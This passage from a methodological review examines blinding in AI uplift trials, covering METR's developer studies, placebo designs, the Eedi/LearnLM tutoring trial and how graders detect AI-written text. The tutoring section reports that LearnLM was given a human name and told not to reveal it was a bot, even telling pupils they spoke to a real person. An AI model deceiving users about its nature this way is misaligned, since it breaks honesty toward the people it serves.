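| von Felten and colleagues, predictive AI | Clicks that missed | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| von Felten and colleagues, fake sensor | Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Clicking on targets is very different from writing a plan with a chatbot. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) came closer by giving each of 162 people one of six real language models. A web page described the model accurately, or as a better or worse model than it was. Participants then used it to recreate an image, write a job-related message and invent funny acronyms.

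Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The descriptions also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, people with an oversold model sent more and shorter messages, and what they submitted was about twice as close to the model's own wording. But the quality of the work depended on the real model, not the description. An AI model graded the work, and its scores agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

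These experiments suggest that belief strongly affects what people expect and say about an AI, but has little effect on how well they do in a short task. They provide much weaker evidence about trials that last weeks, where persistence matters more. Morabito and colleagues also gave everyone an AI, so their study can't show how people respond to going without one.

### METR's developer trial

The most striking gap between impressions and measured time comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. In the trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour for tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs.

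Each developer first listed the tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Listing the tasks first mattered because a developer who already knew AI was available might have chosen different work or split one job into several.

When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They could ignore the AI if they thought it wouldn't help. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long they spent on each task.

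The researchers estimated the effect of AI with the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The forecast accounts for some tasks being harder than others. On average, the tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance they were also slightly harder. After adjusting for this, AI increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

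The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%. When METR asked them at the end, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. A job that would take 100 minutes without AI actually took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it took about 80. Outside experts who hadn't seen the results also predicted a reduction, with 34 economists forecasting 39% and 54 machine-learning experts forecasting 38%.

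The measured times were self-reports too, but they appear to be reliable. On tasks where the researchers could compare these reports with recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. So the developers knew roughly how long each task had taken. But they misjudged how long it would have taken under the other condition, which they never saw because they did each task only once. An uplift study that asks participants how much the AI helped them has the same weakness.

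It isn't clear why the AI felt faster. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and being idle. Some said working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, but others noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor.

Knowing the assignment may have contributed to the slowdown. Several developers said they overused AI because they were in an experiment, although the researchers found no clear link between this overuse and how much a developer slowed down. Optimism could have had a similar effect, since a developer who believes that AI saves time will keep using it when it doesn't. Unlike a placebo effect, this expectancy effect would make the AI look worse.

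The researchers found AI use in three of 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. Contamination at that rate is minor, since it would make a true slowdown of about 20% appear as 19%.

The trial had only 16 developers and used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers now. Its evidence about self-reports may hold up better. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier gap between perception and measurement in mind. If so, knowing about past research changes what people report. METR also has tentative reasons to think the estimates are too high in general.

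### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, but more and more developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI (METR, 2026). One participant in the first trial had already said they probably wouldn't take part again for this reason.

The second trial had ten developers from the first and 47 new ones, who together did more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include a possible slowdown.

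Some developers refused to join. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 20% of the time. If the developer holds back two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only eight tasks and measures a saving of 12.5%. Those eight tasks are still assigned at random, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

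Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned, when they can bias the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks without AI would be quicker on average, and AI would appear to save less time than it did. In the first trial, by contrast, developers accidentally left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it, and the slowdown was still 21% among developers who had left none unfinished.

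METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers now ran AI agents on one task while they worked on another, which made it hard for them to say how long each task took.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a 20% speedup in a reanalysis that deliberately leans towards high values to explore these selection effects. The true speedup could be higher still for developers who stayed away from the trial.

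METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part. The trial would also need more people to detect the same effect. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the work would be less realistic.

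### Medical trials with unblinded patients

Medicine has more evidence on what happens when participants know their treatment, but two of the main studies appear to conflict. *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 12 trials that each randomized patients to a blinded or an unblinded version of the same comparison. Patients who knew their treatment reported a benefit 0.56 standard deviations larger (interval 0.41 to 0.71). In the invented trial of 100 novices, where the standard deviation is 2 points, a bias of that size would add about 1.1 points to the measured uplift.

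In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues compared blinded trials with unblinded trials of similar treatments and found no clear bias from the lack of blinding. For patient-reported outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.91, which means slightly larger benefits in unblinded trials, but the interval ran from 0.61 to 1.34.

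Part of the explanation may be acupuncture, which ten of the 12 trials in the 2014 review tested. The bias was 0.63 standard deviations in those ten and 0.17 in the other two. Multiplying these numbers by about 1.81, a standard approximation, gives the difference in the logarithm of the odds ratio, which allows a comparison with MetaBLIND. A bias of 0.56 then corresponds to a ratio of about 0.36, far outside MetaBLIND's interval, while a bias of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.73, which is inside it. So the studies may not disagree much about treatments other than acupuncture, although two trials are very little evidence.

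The 2014 review used a stronger method, randomized comparisons within trials. MetaBLIND covered a wider range of treatments, but its blinded and unblinded trials may have differed in other ways that hid a bias.

A patient's report of their own pain is more like a participant's opinion of a chatbot than a score on a task. Kosch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 130 medical studies in which placebos affected subjective outcomes but not objective ones. Their own results with word puzzles fit this pattern. The medical evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust participants' ratings of an AI, but less of a reason to distrust their measured performance.

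But the 2014 review also found that control patients who knew they weren't getting the treatment were about 1.8 times as likely to drop out as blinded control patients. They may also have sought other treatments more often, much as a control participant in an AI trial might open a chatbot. Such behaviour can distort even an outcome that an instrument measures.

### Whether to remove expectations or keep them

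Researchers who run uplift trials disagree more about what to do when participants can't be blinded than about whether they can be. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials or were running one. They had approached 53 people, whom they found through published studies and then through interviewees' suggestions. Fourteen of the 16 worked at US institutions, and one worked at an AI company. RAND first published the findings in March 2026 as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*.

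The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized. Six were mainly about biology, and seven tested in some way whether AI could help someone cause serious harm. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000. Three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons, so the interviews give outsiders some insight into work they can't otherwise see. The 16 people interviewed can't represent every team, though, and companies are largely missing from the sample.

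The interviewees said that blinding participants is often infeasible. They suggested blinding the people who assess or analyse the results, which helps but leaves the participants' own expectations in place. Paskov and colleagues conclude that researchers have to choose whether to treat those expectations as a confound (something other than the AI's abilities that affects the result) or as part of how people really use AI.

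Whether a trial should remove the effect of participants' expectations depends on the question it is meant to answer. A researcher who wants to know how much useful information a model provides should try to remove it. So should a researcher comparing two models, because people may work differently with a model they have heard is the best available. A company that wants to know what will happen after a release should keep the effect, since real users will also know they have an AI and may be bolder or more careless because of it.

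But counting the effect of participants' expectations as uplift doesn't justify counting every effect of a lack of blinding. Suppose that in the invented trial the AI's answers add 0.6 points, the confidence of people in the AI arm adds another 0.2, and disappointment lowers the control arm's scores by 0.2. The trial reports an uplift of one point, which overstates both the effect of the answers alone (0.6) and the effect that releasing the AI would have (0.8). The disappointment doesn't count towards the effect of release because people who have never been offered the AI have no reason to feel disappointed.

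Participants' expectations also need to resemble those of people outside the trial. Participants who have just heard a researcher praise a new system may trust it more than ordinary users do. METR's experience also suggests that people's attitudes to working without AI can change considerably within a year. Researchers can at least ask participants before assignment how much they expect the AI to help, as METR did for each task, and report the answers with the result.

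Confidence in an AI might lead someone to attempt a dangerous project they would never have tried alone. Most uplift trials can't measure this effect of expectations because they give everyone the same task. They can measure how well participants do the task, but not how many would have chosen to start it.

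## Trial designs that hide part of the treatment from participants

Participants notice when they are using a chatbot, but researchers can hide which chatbot it is, what result they hope to find, or whether a human helper is using AI. Hiding any of these, however, often changes which effect the trial measures.

### Comparing models without naming them

Researchers can put two models behind the same website, remove the names and logos, and give each participant one of them at random. Everyone knows they have an AI, so enthusiasm about AI in general should be equal in both arms, and nobody is disappointed about not getting one. The trial estimates how much more one model helps than the other.

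A trial that compares only an older model with a newer one can't show whether either helps novices more than the internet alone. Suppose novices score 6.0 with the older model and 6.2 with the newer one. Both models help a lot if novices with only a search engine would have scored 5.0, but both lower scores if those novices would have scored 6.5. The difference between the models is 0.2 in either case.

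Two experiments by Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, show that comparing AI models with each other can give very different results from comparing them with no AI. Both included 13 models and a control group without AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) studied 300 professional translators. Their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train their model. But the 13 models together raised grades by only 0.14 standard deviations over no AI, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.148). Without the control group, the trial would have shown that quality rose with training compute, but not whether using AI improved quality.

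The second experiment, which Merali (2025) published under the same main title, had the opposite result. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did typical tasks from their jobs. AI raised their grades by 0.34 standard deviations, but people with newer models did no better than people with older ones, so a trial that only compared models would have missed the whole gain in quality.

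Participants who don't know a model's name can still soon judge its quality by using it. Merali gave the translators practice tasks so that they could see how well their model performed, and anyone who got several bad translations would have lowered their expectations. This is less worrying than expectations based on a brand name, because real users also learn from a model's mistakes.

Comparing two models suits an important safety question that a company may want to answer, which is how much danger a newer model would add if the older one is already public. But if each of five releases adds 0.2 points, the total increase is a full point, even though each comparison finds only 0.2. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this kind of gradual shift a "boiling frog" problem.

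Adding a third arm with only internet access would solve this, and participants in the other two arms still wouldn't know which model they had. The main obstacle is sample size, because with a standard deviation of 2 points, the trial would need about 800 people per arm to measure a 0.2-point difference between models to within 0.2 points.

### Giving the control arm a weaker assistant or a look-alike interface

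The forecasting experiment *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) gave its control group a weaker chatbot. All participants used websites that looked the same. The treatment groups had GPT-4 Turbo, which gave forecasting advice, while the control group had DaVinci-003, a much smaller model instructed not to make forecasts.

Giving the control group a weaker AI assistant makes the two groups' beliefs about their treatment more alike, since everyone has an AI to talk to. But the trial then measures only the difference between the two assistants. If the weak one adds 0.3 points and the strong one adds 1.0, the measured uplift is 0.7. If the weak one wastes people's time, the measured uplift will be higher than the strong one's uplift over having no AI.

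Giving the control group a look-alike interface with the AI switched off removes only differences in layout. Kelly and colleagues recommend this design, but they also advise giving both arms access to the same information and testing the two interfaces in a pilot. If the control interface is worse than the browser people normally use, the trial would overstate the uplift.

Keeping AI out of the control arm has also become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines now expose control participants to AI. Some researchers therefore limit the control arm to something like the online resources of 2023. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it means comparing AI use with an older version of the internet that people no longer use.

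### Withholding the hypothesis and preparing both arms alike

Researchers can tell participants who has AI without revealing the hypothesis. In *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps*, doctors examined patients' bowels with or without AI that marked suspicious growths. They knew when the AI was on, but not the study's overall design or aims. Such a trial still estimates the effect of AI compared with no AI, and participants feel less pressure to produce the result the researchers want. Hiding the hypothesis has little downside, although people who have just received a chatbot can probably guess it.

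*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* withheld its purpose and all information about the AI from five cardiologists until they had read 100 heart scans. They then had training and read another 100 scans with the AI. Because they didn't know the study's purpose at first, they had no reason to try less hard without the AI. But the AI always came second, so practice could explain part of any improvement.

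In an uplift trial, researchers could tell participants only that the study compares software tools. People in the control arm wouldn't know that other participants had an AI, so they would have less reason to feel disappointed.

Active Site gave all participants the same AI training before assigning them to arms. If only the AI arm were trained, the measured uplift would include the benefit of the training. Shared training also narrows the gap between experienced and inexperienced chatbot users. However, the trial then estimates uplift for people who have just been taught to use a chatbot, which may be higher than for the general public. The training doesn't hide any part of the treatment, and it shows control participants what they are missing.

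Researchers can also ask participants what they expect from AI before they use it. Kosch and colleagues recommend comparing the answers with what participants think after using the system. If sceptics gain as much from AI as enthusiasts do, belief probably isn't producing most of the uplift. If enthusiasts gain more, the cause may be their belief, or they may be better at using chatbots. Asking about AI can reveal the hypothesis, so it makes sense to mix these questions with others.

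### The balanced placebo design

None of these methods separates the effect of having AI from the effect of believing you have it. To do that, researchers have to vary both. The balanced placebo design from drug research does this with four groups. Researchers tell half the participants that they are getting the drug and the other half that they are getting a placebo, but give the drug to only some people in each half.

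Miller, Wendler and Swartzman report in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (2005) that researchers had used the design with healthy volunteers to study substances such as alcohol, caffeine and nicotine. They knew of no trial that had used it with patients, probably because it involves lying to two of the four groups.

Suppose researchers could run the invented trial this way, and the average scores were:

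| | Given AI | Not given AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told they have AI | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Told they have no AI | 5.5 | 5.0 |

An ordinary uplift trial has only the two honest groups. It compares 6.0 with 5.0 and reports an uplift of one point.

Access adds 0.5 points (5.5 − 5.0) among people who believe they have no AI, and believing they have it adds 0.1 points (5.1 − 5.0) among people who don't. *A novel provocation protocol to identify nocebo effects in clinical practice* describes the same two comparisons for drugs. The 0.5 and 0.1 add up to only 0.6 of the full point. The other 0.4 is an interaction, which arises only when people have the AI and know they have it. This could happen if people who know they have an AI ask it more questions.

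Because of the interaction, access has no single effect. It adds 0.5 points for people who think they have no AI and 6.0 − 5.1 = 0.9 points for people who think they have it. Researchers could report the average, 0.7, but it describes neither group. Drug trials have the same problem. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* explains that subtracting the placebo result gives the wrong drug effect if the drug works differently in people who believe they are taking it.

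Interactions also take many participants to measure. With 25 people in each group and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the interaction is 2 × √(4/25) = 0.8 points, twice the size of the interaction. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take 1,600 people instead of 100.

The hardest group to create is the one that is told it has no AI but gets it anyway, because a chatbot only helps people who talk to it. Researchers could disguise its answers as search results, but participants might recognise the style, and many now expect AI in a search engine. Researchers could also claim that a human expert was writing the answers, but participants would then believe they had expert help rather than no help, and they might trust the answers more or ask fewer questions out of politeness.

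It is easier to vary what people believe about a treatment's quality. *Mental Training for Better Achievement* gave students either mental training or a philosophy lecture, and told some in each group that it was effective and others that it wasn't. Morabito and colleagues did something similar with AI by describing real language models as better or worse than they were. Such studies can show whether a model's reputation affects performance, but not what happens when people think they have no AI.

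### The Eedi and LearnLM tutoring trial

Participants can be blind to the use of an AI if its output reaches them through another person. The clearest example with a language model is a trial on Eedi, an online mathematics platform where human tutors help British pupils by text chat. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools and used LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching.

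The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a prewritten hint after a mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each tutoring session, the platform then randomly chose whether the tutor wrote the messages alone or LearnLM drafted them for the tutor to approve, edit or replace. Pupils saw the same screen in both cases. LearnLM had a human name and instructions not to reveal that it was a bot. The 17 tutors sent 74% of its 3,617 drafts without changes.

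| Share of pupils answering correctly | Hint | Tutor alone | Tutor with LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

On questions about the next topic, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after a session with LearnLM than after one with a tutor alone. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the result is promising but not conclusive. The questions were multiple-choice, so no grader's opinion could affect the scores.

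Only the comparison between the two kinds of tutoring was blind. Pupils who got a hint could see that nobody was chatting with them, so some of the gap between hints and tutoring may come from tutored pupils feeling that someone was paying attention to them.

The tutors also knew when they were working with LearnLM. One told the researchers she had started to feel disappointed when she didn't get its suggestions, and a disappointed tutor might put less effort into a session. Others said they had learned new ways to ask questions by working with it. If they used these in sessions without LearnLM, its measured benefit would be too small.

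The pupils' blinding may not have been perfect either. One tutor thought LearnLM's emojis seemed fake and that pupils noticed. Tutors often deleted them.

The trial estimates the effect of giving qualified teachers AI drafts. It can't show how pupils would do with LearnLM alone, because the tutors changed about a quarter of its messages.

### What is lost when AI works through someone else

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared a real AI system with a sham one in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*. The alerts appeared on a screen that only an observer could see, and the observer passed them to the doctor, who didn't know which system was running. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 34% of patients with the real AI and 28% with the sham.

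In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* by He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), cardiologists reviewed heart measurements made by either an AI or an ultrasound technician. The researchers blinded the cardiologists partly by showing the AI's markings for only one heartbeat, as a technician would normally do, although the AI could have marked every beat. When asked who had made the measurement, the cardiologists were right for 32% of the scans, wrong for 24% and unsure about the rest.

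An uplift trial could copy this approach by giving every novice a human adviser to text and giving half of the advisers an AI. If the advisers put everything in their own words, the novices might not be able to tell whether their adviser had one. But the trial would then measure how well advisers use AI. Novices would no longer have to work out what to ask a chatbot or notice when it was wrong, which is largely what uplift trials exist to test. The design suits AI that will reach people through a teacher or a doctor, but it is a poor fit for testing what a novice could do alone with a chatbot.

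### Deception and consent

Miller and colleagues distinguish withholding information from lying. Patients in an ordinary placebo trial know they might get a placebo, so researchers withhold the assignment without saying anything false. The Eedi trial was mostly like this, since the consent process told pupils that their tutors might use AI. But LearnLM's instructions included a sample reply to rude pupils that reminded them they were speaking to a real person. That was only partly true, even though a tutor checked every message.

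Researchers can't use the balanced placebo design without lying to participants. The American Psychological Association's rules, as Miller and colleagues quote them, allow deception if the study is valuable enough, no honest method would work, and the researchers don't expect to cause physical pain or severe distress. Researchers must also explain the deception afterwards. Miller and colleagues argue that these rules aren't enough, because participants never decide whether to accept being deceived. They propose "authorized deception", in which researchers state in the consent form that they have misdescribed parts of the study and will explain them at the end.

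Warning participants that they might be misinformed could make them suspicious. In one experiment with 68 psychology students, those who were warned gave much the same answers as those who weren't, but psychology students may expect to be deceived anyway. A warning could be a bigger problem in an AI trial, because a suspicious participant can test a fake chatbot with a few questions.

If a fake chatbot gives wrong answers, participants may remember them or act on them. Kelly and colleagues require ethics approval and a debriefing for any deception, and here the debriefing would also have to correct the false information.

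Participants' beliefs barely changed their performance in the short experiments with sham AI, so researchers probably would not learn enough from such deception to justify it in most uplift trials. It is easier to justify in trials that last weeks, but researchers would also have to keep up the deception for much longer.

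## How AI writing style tells graders which group a text came from

To keep graders blind, Kelly and colleagues recommend removing metadata, shuffling the order of the texts and using graders who have no other role in the study. These steps don't change the wording of the texts, which often shows signs of chatbot use.

Those traces can get into a text in several ways. In the invented trial of 100 novices, a participant short of time might paste the chatbot's whole answer into the plan. Others might paste two paragraphs and write the rest, or ask the chatbot to polish a finished draft. Even a participant who types every word may copy the chatbot's outline, because after a day of reading its answers, they think a good plan looks like that.

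A grader may recognize AI-assisted text by its numbered steps, bold headings, unusual length, connecting words such as "therefore", frequent use of words like "crucial", or references to papers that don't exist. People without AI also write lists and long answers, so a grader can rarely identify the group from a single cue. But any cue that is more common in one arm helps the grader guess.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

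*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, an uplift study published in February 2026, measured some of these habits. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, recruiting 57 biology novices. With AI, participants could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Without it, they had ordinary internet search but had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries.

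Ten of the novices had backgrounds mostly outside science, such as English, film and communications. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one arm, usually for a single long coding or design task.

The ten participants picked their task labels from a shared spreadsheet, which set whether they started with or without AI. The conditions then alternated, so participants could probably tell whether they would have AI for a task before picking it, and someone could have saved the easy-looking tasks for one condition. The researchers limited this by giving the benchmarks code names and telling participants to work on whichever benchmark had the fewest completed tasks, and there is no sign that anyone exploited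 the system. Randomizing the order of conditions and revealing each one only after the participant had picked a task would have prevented this.

The study used eight benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice sets with a limit of an hour and a half per task to a six-part design exercise that could take 13 hours. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study describes this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, which is slightly misleading because the figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times.

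Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight benchmarks. The researchers also had scores from experts working without AI on four of the benchmarks, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On the eighth benchmark, the long design exercise, the control arm averaged 0.58 out of 1 and the AI arm 0.53, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that AI added little there because they had given everyone the key research paper. They had also left out some of the instructions by mistake, so they had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for one part of the exercise.

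The researchers acknowledge that participants' expectations could have biased the results, and note that "no placebo for LLM treatment exists". They kept the staff who collected the data from seeing any results until collection had ended, and from seeing the answers, except for two benchmarks that were already public.

### How AI access changed participants' writing

The researchers then compared how people wrote with and without AI. They used pattern-matching software and AI models that weren't told which condition a text came from.

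| Feature of the text | Change with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step lists | +22.3 percentage points | 18.5 to 26.0 |
| Length | +37.8 words | 23.8 to 51.0 |
| Sources mentioned | +0.38 per text | 0.27 to 0.50 |
| Connecting words, as a share of the text | +0.8 percentage points | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Specialist terms, as a share of the text | −0.5 percentage points | −0.8 to −0.1 |
| Clarity | −0.09 standard deviations | −0.15 to −0.02 |

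The study's main text gives the figure for lists as a share of responses, but an appendix labels it a count. If the appendix is right, the figure means about 22 extra lists per 100 texts, and several of those could be in the same text.

Some of these differences would help a grader much more than others. An increase of 0.8 percentage points in connecting words is about one extra "therefore" in every 125 words, which a grader would not notice in a single text. The 38 extra words are easier to spot, but only because participants without AI wrote such short responses, about 41 words on average. In a two-page plan, 38 extra words would not help a grader tell the groups apart.

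Most of the measured text seems to have been notes and reflections, not the scored answers. The researchers also asked each group for different reflections. People who had used AI described what they used it for and where it had misled them, while people without it described how they had managed. These different questions may explain some of the extra length. The researchers think many responses contained text written by a model, which is plausible, but the data can't separate the two explanations. Many of the sample notes also mention the AI outright, so a reader wouldn't need stylistic cues to identify the group.

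The measurements are useful for a different kind of trial, in which experts judge the text itself. They don't show that this study's scores were biased, since many of its tasks had answer keys.

### How small cues add up

A grader can combine weak cues into a fairly strong guess. The calculation uses odds, the chance that a text came from the AI arm divided by the chance that it came from the control arm:

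new odds = old odds × (share of AI-arm texts with the cue / share of control texts with the cue)

Suppose 40% of AI-arm texts and 17.7% of control texts contain a list. These shares are invented, but the 22.3-point gap between them comes from the Scale AI and SecureBio study. If the arms are the same size, a text has a 50% chance of coming from the AI arm before a grader reads it. If the grader sees a list, that chance rises to 40/(40 + 17.7), or about 69%.

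If the text also has a second, independent cue that is twice as common in the AI arm, the odds double to 4.52 and the probability rises to about 82%. Two more such cues would raise it to 95%. Few graders would do this arithmetic, but they may well feel that a plan "reads like ChatGPT".

But most texts won't contain every cue. If the second cue appears in 40% of AI-arm texts and 20% of control texts, then 16% of AI-arm texts and less than 4% of control texts contain both cues. A grader who always picks the more likely arm would be right about 61% of the time using lists alone and 65% of the time using both cues. So a grader can be quite sure about a few texts while doing little better than guessing on the rest.

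Cues also tend to overlap. Lists make a text longer, so a grader who has already noticed a list learns less from the length. Suppose that among texts with lists, 60% of those from the AI arm and 50% of those from the control arm are unusually long. Length then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the probability that the text came from the AI arm rises from 69% to 73% instead of 82%.

If the AI really helps, graders can use a text's quality as a cue to its group, even when the writing style is perfectly disguised. In the invented trial, the AI arm averages 6 and the control arm 5, with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores in each arm follow a bell curve, a plan that deserves an 8 is about 1.9 times as likely to come from the AI arm, so a grader could guess its arm with 65% confidence from quality alone.

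### How well people recognize AI text

People vary widely in how well they recognize AI text, and experience with AI seems to matter a lot. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid people to judge nonfiction articles, half of them written by AI. Four readers who didn't use AI for writing judged 60 articles. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing, even though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

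Five people who often used AI for writing judged whether each of the 300 articles in the study was written by a human or by AI. Their majority vote was wrong about only one. When they explained their decisions, they mentioned vocabulary in 53% of cases and sentence structure, such as a habit of listing exactly three things, in 36%. They also looked for flawless grammar and quotations that all sounded alike.

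The majority vote overstates how well individual readers did. One of the five recognized only 59% of the AI articles, compared with 88% to 97% for the others. This reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and missed all 30 articles written by an OpenAI model that the researchers had told to avoid typical AI habits. A trial with one or two graders per plan relies on individual judgment rather than a vote of five.

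Professional expertise in the subject doesn't guarantee that a grader can recognize AI writing. A systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. In another study, mental health clinicians couldn't distinguish AI advice from expert advice. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers with machine-learning expertise couldn't reliably pick out research abstracts that AI had written or edited, though they were confident they could.

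*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that is closer to the invented trial because the texts were one-page project plans. Researchers in physics and astronomy wrote eight plans, and three AI models from mid-2025 wrote 24 more for the same eight projects. All the plans followed one template. Four experienced scientists judged them without knowing who wrote each plan or how many came from AI.

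These reviewers recognized 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, and individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", had a tidy five-step structure, cited no papers or gave timelines in round numbers. They suspected a human when they saw specific citations, insider jargon or the word "we". But they often disagreed about what a feature meant, and one reviewer guessed "AI" for a plan just because they had already guessed "human" for two others.

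If graders in an uplift trial did equally well, a verdict of "AI" would multiply the odds that a text came from the AI arm by 79/28, or about 2.8. With arms of equal size, the verdict would be right 74% of the time. The real figure could be higher because the researchers had used ChatGPT to correct spelling and grammar in the human plans, which removed mistakes that a trial's control arm would leave in. It could be lower because novices without AI couldn't produce the insider jargon that showed some of the plans were written by scientists. The estimate for human plans also comes from only eight texts.

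| Readers | Texts | AI texts recognized | Human texts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five frequent AI users (Russell and colleagues) | 300 articles | 87% on average | 94% on average |
| Four people who didn't write with AI (Russell and colleagues) | 60 articles | 57% | 48% |
| Four scientists (Liu and colleagues) | 32 project plans | 79% | 72% |
| 63 lecturers (*Is it Cake or is it AI?*) | Academic excerpts | 57% | 64% |

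A little instruction may close much of the gap between these groups. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one reader studied a short summary of typical AI patterns and then correctly classified 108 of 120 research paper introductions as written by Claude or by people. This was only one reader, who might have done well without the summary. But a grader who has marked AI-assisted work for a year has had far more practice than a short summary provides.

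### How well software recognizes AI text

Some trials use an AI model as the grader, and the newest models recognize AI text much better than most people do. When Liu and colleagues gave the same 32 plans to Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, both models classified every plan correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, identified only 67% of the AI plans, fewer than the human reviewers did.

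*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models on 860 documents, with a simple prompt and no special training. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55% when judging who had written the prose. Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, averaged 94%. It identified 96.5% of the texts that AI had written entirely and didn't mistake any of the human texts for AI.

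AI text is also changing, but detectors seem to have kept up so far. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested three generations of models as detectors and found that average accuracy rose from 52.0% in the oldest generation to 93.7% in the newest. Text from newer models was harder to classify, with average accuracy across all detectors falling from 80% on text from Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, to 72.8% on text from Claude Opus 4.7.

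AI models also differ from one another in how they write. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that correctly identified which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a similar test with four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%. It fell only to 93.0% when the researchers limited the models to one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they banned lists and other formatting. Shuffling the words barely reduced accuracy, so much of the signal must lie in which words a model chooses.

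This experiment included no human writing, so it doesn't measure how well anyone can tell AI writing from human writing. The classifier was trained on 10,000 texts from each model, far more than a grader will read. The result matters most for trials that compare two unnamed models, where a perceptive grader or an AI grader might learn to recognize each one.

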